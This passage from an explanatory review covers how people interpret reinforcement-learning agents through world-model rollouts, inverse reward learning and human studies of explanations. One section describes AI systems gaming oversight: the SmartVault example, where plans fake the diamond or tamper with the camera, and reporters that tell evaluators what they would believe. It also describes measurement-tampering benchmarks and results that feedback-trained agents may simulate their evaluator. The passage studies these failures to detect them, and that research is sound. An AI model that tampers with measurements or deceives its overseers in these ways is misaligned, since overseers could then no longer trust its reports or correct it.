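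A belief map has weaknesses that a rollout doesn't. It adds up visits over time, so it loses their order. Early in a taxi journey, the map overlays several possible routes, including the way out and the way back, and it narrows to a single path only later. Maps also grow quickly. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so a complete table would contain 3,000 maps of 3,000 entries each, or nine million numbers. Yau and colleagues suggest recording a small set of human concepts instead. A chess program's move could then be explained by the pinned knight it is expected to lead to.

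A map includes everything the agent expects, so it also doesn't distinguish the outcomes the agent is aiming at from the others. The taxi's map, for example, shows the streets it drives through as well as the destination. Yau and colleagues' phrase "intended outcome" tends to hide this limitation.

### The box, the square or the route

A single rollout doesn't show why the agent chose its actions. In the corner example, the agent steps up and then right, which pushes the box onto the target and leaves the player on the square where the box used to be. The agent may be trying to get the box onto the target or to reach that square, or it may just have learned to walk up and then right. The frames would be the same in all three cases.

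The rejected plan rules out the explanation that the agent valued only reaching the box's old square. Stepping right and then up also takes the player there in two moves, but it pushes the box into the corner. An agent that valued only reaching the square would rate the two plans equally, but this agent gave them returns of 3.32 and 2.35.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) says that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, a robot surgeon's patient dies during an operation. Even if withholding surgery had also been certain to cause death, it would not have been as good for the robot as operating, so the robot did not intend the death.

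In the corner example, the rejected plan would be as good as the chosen one if it were also guaranteed to put the box on the target, so the agent intended that outcome. The rejected plan already takes the player to the box's old square and is still worse, so the agent did not intend to reach that square. The definition also counts a useful intermediate step as intended if the agent intends the final outcome. Standing to the left of the box is intended because the agent has to stand there to push it. The chosen rollout does not reveal which of these the agent intended, because it shows the means, the end and the side effects in the same way.

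The goal of walking up and then right survives the comparison of the two plans, but a change to the level can rule it out. Suppose an experimenter puts a wall on the square above the player, which is also the square to the left of the box:

| What the agent is after | What it does in the changed level |
|---|---|
| The box on the target | Leaves this box alone and works on another |
| The box's old square | Steps right and then up, pushing the box into the corner |
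| The route up and then right | Tries to walk into the wall |

Such tests are easy to run on an agent with a world model, because researchers can start its rollouts from an altered position without building the level. The results are only as reliable as the world model's predictions for that position. Reverse world models automate part of the search for useful tests by generating situations in which the agent would have acted differently.

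Even engineers who wrote an agent's reward function may have to guess at its goal, because the trained network may have learned a different goal that earned the same rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both in every situation that training covers. For example, if every target in training is red, "push boxes onto targets" and "push boxes onto red squares" lead to the same moves.

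Training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof of this assumes that the training method has no tendency to favour one successful agent over another. A real method may favour the right goal, but the rewards alone wouldn't make it do so. Rollouts from the training levels wouldn't expose the problem, but one from a level with a blue target and a red patch of floor might.

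### How much behaviour can reveal about rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They analyse both demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. The comparisons resemble what a viewer gets from a display of chosen and rejected plans.

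Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much remains open. They consider agents that choose better actions more often but give every action some chance. Suppose an observer knows such an agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly, as well as the probability $\mathcal{T}$ of each next state. For any function $v$ whatsoever, the reward function

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

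leads to exactly that policy, with $v$ as the agent's values. The constant $\lambda$ sets how random the agent's choices are.

For example, suppose an agent steps up with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The total advantage of "up" over "right" must then be $\log 9$, or about 2.20. Moving up may earn 2.20 more reward and lead to an equally good position. Alternatively, the two moves may earn the same reward, but the position after "right" is worth 2.44 less, or 2.20 after discounting. The agent behaves the same way whether it is avoiding the step right or the position that step leads to.

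In general, a reward function for $n$ states and $k$ actions has $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state, and Cao and colleagues show that these correspond to the agent's values. An observer who knows the policy and the values can work out the reward function.

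This is a good argument for displaying value estimates, which supply the information that behaviour lacks. In the example, the estimates for the two positions would show whether the agent is avoiding the step or the place. But the result applies to the exact values of an agent that acts optimally for its reward. A trained network's values are approximate, and a display would show them for only a few positions.

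Observing an agent in varied situations can substitute for knowing the values. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the policy in two sufficiently different environments with the same rewards can determine those rewards up to an added constant. Knowing the policy under two different discount factors can also be enough. In the example, an experimenter could change what lies to the right. An agent avoiding the step itself would still avoid it, but one avoiding the place might now step right. If the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

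An agent that always takes its best action reveals little about its reward function, because the observer learns only that no other action was better. Even a reward function that rewards every action equally would fit this behaviour. A display that shows the probability of each action is therefore more useful for inferring the reward function than one that shows only the top action.

The remaining ambiguity doesn't always matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If a robot keeps doing the same job in the same kitchen, its owner may not need to know which reward function is right. Cao and colleagues stress the opposite case, where an observer wants to predict what an agent will do after its environment changes and may need to know the specific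 rewards.

### A picture of the diamond

It can be hard to tell even what the agent expects, because many world models predict what a sensor will record, not what will be true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. Its AI system controls many devices that people don't know how to operate. A learned predictor takes in video from a camera in the building and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

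Some sequences of actions stop the thief. Others let the thief take the diamond but leave a convincing fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted image is the same in all these cases, and it is correct, because the camera will show a diamond in each.

The errors in the last section all involved predictions that didn't match what happened. Here the camera later records exactly what the system predicted, so comparing the two images wouldn't show whether the diamond is gone. The diamond may be gone even if the decoder is perfect, the predicted image determines the choice of action and the viewer reads the image correctly.

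Searching for plans that look good on video makes the system more likely to choose one that fools the camera. Suppose the system tries 10,000 plans against a skilled thief. Five protect the diamond and 20 fool the camera. All 25 look equally good on video, so if the system picks one of them at random, there is an 80% chance that the plan fools the camera.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them.

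In this example, the rollout can also leave the system's goal ambiguous. A system that protects the diamond and one that protects only the image of the diamond produce the same rollout whenever the easiest way to keep the image is to keep the diamond.

### Asking for facts instead of frames

Instead of decoding the predictor's latent state into an image, engineers could train a different decoder to use that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues call this decoder a reporter. They argue that the latent state must in some sense represent the tampering, because otherwise the predictor couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards.

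That argument may not cover every hidden fact. As the example of the two checkmates showed, a model can discard details that don't affect what it has to predict. The predictor may not keep track of whether the diamond is real if that never affects what the cameras record.

Decoders of this general type already exist. *Semantic World Models* (2025) describes a model that takes an image, a sequence of actions and a question about the future, and answers the question without generating any frames. The paper argues that any desired outcome can be expressed as a set of yes-or-no questions. For language models, *Split Personality Training* (2026) mentions two decoders that interpret a model's activations, LatentQA and Activation Oracles. It also cites work by Mallen and Belrose in which simple probes recovered correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong, so the information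 is at least sometimes present in the activations.

Training the reporter is difficult because someone has to supply the correct answers. People can do that only for situations they understand, and Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would give the same answers in all of those situations. The direct translator reports what the predictor's latent state represents, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video. If a plan results in the diamond being gone but the video still shows it, in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

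Suppose the training set contains 1,000 questions that people have answered correctly. Both reporters get all 1,000 right, so training does not favour the direct translator. If people answer one question wrongly, the human simulator copies the mistake and still matches all 1,000 answers, while the direct translator matches only 999.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels and look for a case in which each would fail:

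- A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then supplies the correct answers. A reporter could still pass by simulating a more thorough human observer, and it would miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows.
- AI assistants help people to understand more of the world. The predictor's training may still discover things faster than the assistants can explain them.
- People adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. That model may have no concept that corresponds to "diamond", so people couldn't use it to answer the question.

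The last problem is ontology mismatch. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Simulators provide labels that don't depend on human judgement. Barker and Leonetti's narrator describes the simulator's true states, so it could report a theft that no camera shows. A reporter trained this way would lose accuracy if it only simulated a person watching the video. But hidden facts have no labels outside the simulator, so nobody can check in the same way whether the reporter stays accurate there.

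Another idea, described in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the image is the same, while the direct translator's answer depends on what really happened. But a reporter could also earn this reward by adding random variation to its answers.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the problem that researchers can experiment on. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the program may remove the diamond from it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the code removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions behind the other two measurements, so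 all three report a diamond.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself. They have 5,000 programs whose measurements are known to be accurate and 20,000 whose measurements may not be. About the larger set, 10% of the programs give three false readings of a diamond. The best techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did worse than a model trained on the true answers. This is evidence that partial detection is possible, but the text and code are much simpler than a physical scene, so it doesn't show that detection would work for a robot.

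Friedl and colleagues prove a more general limit on training that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn, every agent that does as well as possible in training will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, however much correct feedback it gives.

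Like their result about goals, this one assumes a training method that doesn't favour one successful agent over another, so it shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the result doesn't cover ontology mismatch. Nor does the proof cover feedback based on the agent's internal computation, and they suggest interpretability methods for future work.

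*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different approach for language models. During training, the model receives information about the evaluator's quality, which ranges from weak to strong. In use, it has to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. No training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly from weaker evaluators.

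## What people learn from seeing imagined futures

A display can reflect an agent's computation perfectly and still teach its viewer nothing. People can also learn something useful from a picture that the agent never used. Finding out how much they learn takes experiments with people, which can measure at least five different things:

- whether people predict the agent's actions better
- whether they find the cause of a failure
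- whether they are satisfied with the explanation
- whether they trust the agent more
- whether they trust it more when it is reliable and less when it isn't

A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), participants rated visual feedback about a robot's plan above auditory feedback, both for understanding the plan and for trust. Because participants rated their own understanding, the ratings don't show whether they understood the plan correctly. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes a design that measures prediction, confidence and trust separately. Participants watch ten short clips of a robot moving near people and choose what it will do next. They then rate their confidence in that answer and their trust in the robot. Researchers can then check whether the confident participants were right.

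### The kitchen the agent expected

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether images from a world model help people who aren't AI experts. Their agent is a modified DreamerV3. Their method starts when a user complains that the agent took one action when the user wanted another.

A forward world model can show what the wanted action would have led to. Singh and colleagues argue that the user already knows this or can work it out. They therefore added a reverse world model, which generates an earlier state in which the agent would have taken the wanted action:

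$$\text{forward: } \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad \text{reverse: } \Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

In their hypothetical example, a robot doesn't do what its user expects because a pallet is the wrong colour. A forward rollout would show the result of the action the user wanted. The reverse model's image would show the pallet in the colour that makes the robot take that action, so the user could fix the problem by changing the pallet. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and notes that methods like this, which show what would have to change, are under-represented.

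To train the reverse model, Singh and colleagues run the agent's recorded experience backwards. The model learns to predict each state from the state that came after it and the action in between. It never consults the policy, but Bayes' rule shows how the policy still affects its output:

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \propto \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\;\rho(s_t).$$

Here $\rho(s_t)$ is how often a state occurs in the recordings and $\pi$ is the policy that produced them. The model is therefore more likely to generate states in which the agent often took the wanted action during training. The finished agent would plausibly take that action there too, but it might not, because the recordings can include moves from earlier versions of the policy. Engineers could check by giving the generated image to the finished agent, but Singh and colleagues don't report doing so.

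The researchers recruited 70 people online and asked them why a robot had failed to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter. The recipes called for ingredients such as lava, so that common sense would be little help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the robot's surroundings. All the participants watched a video of the attempt and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the robot had expected. The other 33 did not see these images.

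Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases. That gives 16 possible answers, so a random guess would be right 6.25% of the time.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.16% | 27.27% |
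| Removed an essential object | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four scenarios | 64.86% | 26.52% |

Every difference was statistically significant. The group with generated images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower mental workload. They took about as long per scenario as the others, 3.55 minutes compared with 3.68.

### Did people need the world model?

The images clearly helped people diagnose failures, but a simpler picture might have worked just as well. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfit their agents by training each one in a single fixed layout. The agents never experienced a missing, moved or blocked object, so they were likely to fail when something changed. A reverse model trained on the same experience would tend to generate that one layout, and participants could then find the cause of a failure by comparing the generated layout with the changed one.

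A screenshot of the original kitchen would have allowed the same comparison. The control group received no such image, so the study doesn't show whether people benefited from the reverse model itself or just from seeing the kitchen as it used to be. A third group given screenshots could have settled this. The difference would matter more for an agent trained in many kitchens, because no single screenshot would show what it expected. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model may need wider exploration during training to handle states far from the agent's usual experience.

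The study also had no condition with misleading images. If a generated image put the stove in the wrong place, a viewer might blame the stove and miss the real cause. In the examples that Ruan and colleagues illustrate, differences between a robot's predicted and actual futures often involved important details such as failed grasps, blocked movements or misplaced objects. Researchers could include some false images in a similar study and count how many participants notice.

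### When more trust is better

Both groups in the coffee study watched the same agents struggle with the same tasks, so the group that trusted the agents more had not seen more reliable ones. Some of that trust may have been in the explanations, since one questionnaire item is about being wary of "the tool". It would be reasonable to trust a helpful error report more, but the study gives no evidence that people should have trusted the agents more.

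Trust is calibrated if people rely on an agent when it is right and step in when it is wrong. A simple measure is

$$C = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{agent right}) - P(\text{rely} \mid \text{agent wrong}).$$

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time. With one display, people rely on it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of those where it is wrong, so $C$ is 0.10. With another, they rely on it in 75% and 20% of those cases, so $C$ is 0.55. People rely on the agent much more overall with the first display (87% of cases compared with 58.5%), and that display would probably do better on a trust questionnaire. But people make the right decision 76.5% of the time with the second display and 69% with the first, which is slightly less than the 70% they would get by relying on the agent every time.

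To measure calibration, researchers need agents or situations that differ in reliability, and participants have to decide case by case whether to let the agent act.

The choice of examples can also raise trust without improving calibration. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank an agent's recorded runs and pick one with a particularly good outcome. They then force the agent to take a different action at each point along the run and show that the alternatives turn out worse. They present this as a step towards trustworthy agents but don't test it on people. A viewer who saw only this run would learn why its actions were good, but not how often the agent does worse.

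### Comparing what happened with what could have happened

Two other studies showed people videos of alternative futures. The videos came from the agents' actual simulators, so errors in a learned world model couldn't have misled the viewers.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether videos help people predict how an agent will behave in unfamiliar situations. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room of a small grid world and usually failed when it started in another. Each participant saw ten videos. One group saw what the agent did after a separate exploration policy had guided it to varied places. A second group saw random runs from the familiar room, and a third saw runs that included moments when the agent was especially sure of its action.

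Participants then had to pick the agent's real behaviour in the new room from three videos. Those who had seen the varied starting points were right 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The other groups did far worse than chance: those who had seen random runs were right 4% of the time, and those who had seen the confident moments 15%. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded, and these two groups had never seen the agent in the room where it failed. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Accurate videos can therefore mislead people when they show only a narrow set of situations.

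Each group had only ten participants. In a second task, people predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given position, and their scores ranged from 63% to 69% with no significant difference between the groups.

Understanding an agent's preferences is different from predicting its actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested this understanding with simulated cars on a motorway. The cars earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and participants had to judge which of two rewards a car prioritised.

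The study divided 115 people into four groups. The first group saw the car's actual path together with the path it would have taken after its second-best action. The second saw bars that split the car's value estimate by type of reward. The third saw both, and the fourth saw only a summary of the car's driving. In a later study, 49 people tried all three types of explanation.

| What participants saw | Correct in the first study | Correct in the second study |
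|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested |
| Two paths | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Two paths and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone. This fits the example of plans A and B, where the frames made sense only with the value estimate beside them. Only the combination scored above 50%, which is what guessing would score if each question had only two possible answers. Amitai and colleagues, however, describe both single explanations as better than random.

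People's preferences didn't match their performance. In the second study, 57% ranked the two paths first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though the combination had helped participants most. One participant called it "too confusing". Satisfaction and confidence ratings didn't differ significantly between the types of explanation. A developer who chose a display by users' preferences might well have picked the less useful one.

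Showing people alternative situations, as a reverse world model does, may also help them predict actions. In *RACCER* (2023), people who had seen situations where an agent would act differently later predicted agents' actions with 76.19% accuracy. The study compared two ways of generating such situations, so this figure doesn't show how much seeing them helped.

### Searching a planner's tree for mistakes

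People have also examined rollouts that an agent used to choose its actions. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) built an interface for an agent that plays a two-player strategy game. The agent uses a learned world model to search a tree of possible futures. The model's states consist of readable quantities such as troop numbers and the health of each base, so the interface can draw them without a trained decoder.

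Five of the system's developers and designers spent about four hours looking for flaws. They started with 13 games the agent had lost and concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. In one imagined future, a damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow. In another case, two futures differed in a part of the map that neither player's action could have affected. The team could recognise these as errors in the world model without seeing what happened in the game.

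The study shows that experts can find real faults in an agent's rollouts, but it had no comparison group, and its five participants already knew the system well.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled experiment with the same game and people who knew this type of game. Both groups could see the agent's search tree, but one also followed a structured review based on US Army debriefings, describing what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. People in this group were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. The result shows that a good procedure helps people use a search tree, but it doesn't measure how much the tree itself helps, because everyone had one. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) report in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, an earlier study of the same procedure, that participants used the agent's explanations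 to show that some of its predictions were false.

### Robot videos

No published study appears to have tested what people learn about a robot from watching its generated video plan. When researchers ask people to rate such videos, they usually ask about quality. In *MIND-V* (2025), 30 volunteers with technical backgrounds judged whether generated videos followed the instruction, looked physically plausible and were free of visual faults. A video could score well on all three criteria even if the robot then did something different from what the video showed.

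*Learning Primitive Embodied World Models* (2025) suggests that an operator could watch a predicted video through augmented reality and correct the plan before the robot moves. The paper lists this as a possible application and doesn't test it.

A fairly simple experiment could test this by showing one group the starting image, the instruction and the robot's video, and another group only the image and the instruction. Everyone would predict what the robot was about to do and whether it would succeed, and the robot would then act. The test should include attempts in which the video is wrong. Viewers may well be too optimistic, since VideoVLA's imagined attempts looked successful more often than the robot succeeded.

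### Legible and predictable motion

The roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguish between predictable and legible motion. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the movement. Legibility in this sense is a property of the movement, whereas the legibility of a display concerns what a person can tell from the display.

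The two properties can conflict. Suppose a robot arm starts midway between a red cup and a blue one, and either could be its goal. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the first part of a movement $\xi$, an observer should believe in goal $G$ with probability

$$P(G \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(\xi \mid G')\,P(G')}.$$

Suppose the observer expects a nearly straight start with probability 0.5 if the goal is the red cup and 0.4 if it is the blue one. After seeing that start, the observer is only 56% sure that the goal is the red cup. A wide swing towards the red side might have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01. It is much less predictable, but seeing it makes the observer 91% sure.

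A display can reveal the goal without changing the movement. If a screen shows the gripper closing around the red cup, the robot can take the straight path and the viewer still knows where it is going. But the display has to include the part of the plan that distinguishes one goal from another. The first second of video might look the same whichever cup the robot is reaching for, so a designer might show the final frame first. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) compared three strategies for communicating a warehouse robot's plan. Ten participants read the plan a piece at a time and guessed the robot's goal after each piece. Researchers could test imagined frames the same way and count how many a viewer needs to identify the goal.

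Exaggerating the displayed movement would make the robot's goal clearer, but it would be riskier because the display would be less faithful to the planned movement. If the screen showed a wide swing and the arm then moved in a straight line, the viewer would know which cup the robot was reaching for but might be standing in the arm's way.

### How many futures to show

No one has established how many rollouts a person can use, and the right number probably depends on the task. Amitai and colleagues showed four situations per car because, in pilot studies, more situations made the task longer and more mentally demanding. Ten videos were barely enough for Frost and colleagues' participants to beat chance, even with varied starting points. The strategy-game agent can consider up to 3,000 two-step futures per decision (20 × 10 pairs of actions at the first step and 5 × 3 at the second). Lam and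 colleagues' interface first shows only the best path and lets the user open others.

Starting with the chosen plan and one alternative seems sensible for someone supervising an agent, provided that the alternative leads somewhere different. The second-best action often doesn't. When Amitai and colleagues picked situations by the difference in value between actions, the cars tended to return to their original course after a single changed action, so the two paths were almost identical. They got better examples by comparing the states at the end of each pair of paths:

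$$\text{importance} = \left|V(s^{\text{chosen}}_{t+k}) - V(s^{\text{alternative}}_{t+k})\right|,$$

where $V$ is the agent's value estimate and $k$ is the number of steps shown, which was seven. An error in the value estimate could still hide an important alternative, so users also need a way to request others.

Summaries can cover many more rollouts than a person could watch. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, studied an agent that collects fuel and heads for a goal while an opponent chases it. They generated many runs and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict what the agent would do. One rule from the real runs was that the agent heads straight for the goal if it is closer to the goal than to the piece of fuel nearest the goal.

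One set of trees was built from real runs and another from runs imagined with a learned world model. Both sets were tested on real runs, and the trees built from imagined runs were almost as accurate. They were 85.91% accurate at predicting whether the agent would succeed, compared with 86.92% for the trees built from real runs, and 75.52% accurate at predicting its next objective, compared with 78.36%.

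These figures make the summaries look better than they are because some outcomes were much more common than others. If an agent succeeds in 85% of runs, a rule that always predicts success is 85% accurate but never identifies a failure. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy for each outcome, so that rule would score 50%. The trees from imagined data had a balanced accuracy of 63.07% for success and 37.76% for the next objective. They described common behaviour much better than rare behaviour, and the rare behaviour may be what a supervisor most needs to know about. Acharya and colleagues didn't test whether people understand an agent better with these trees.

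### Showing uncertainty

Frost and colleagues noticed an assumption among their participants that an agent always acts the same way in the same situation. Showing only one rollout may reinforce this assumption.

Showing several samples, as in the slippery-cup example, is less practical when an outcome is rare. If a robot drops a cup in 5% of its imagined futures, a viewer would need 59 independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one drop. It would be more practical to group the samples by outcome, show one example of each and give the counts, such as "57 placed, 3 dropped". The system would need a reliable way to recognise each outcome. Acharya and colleagues use hand-written tests for events such as reaching the goal or being caught, but a kitchen robot would need many more such tests.

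An accurate count of imagined successes can still mix two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a system uses ten world models and reports a 90% chance of success. All ten models might predict a 90% chance, which suggests that the result depends on luck. Or nine might predict certain success and one certain failure, which suggests that the models haven't been trained on enough relevant data to agree. More training data could settle the disagreement but wouldn't remove the luck. A viewer who sees only "90%" can't tell whether to accept the risk or train the robot further, so the display should also show how much the models disagree.

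The models may also agree on a wrong prediction, especially if they all learned from successful demonstrations. A display could guard against this by showing how often similar forecasts came true, for example that the robot succeeded in 65 of the last 100 attempts where the video showed success. Researchers would still have to test whether people use this record to decide when to step in.
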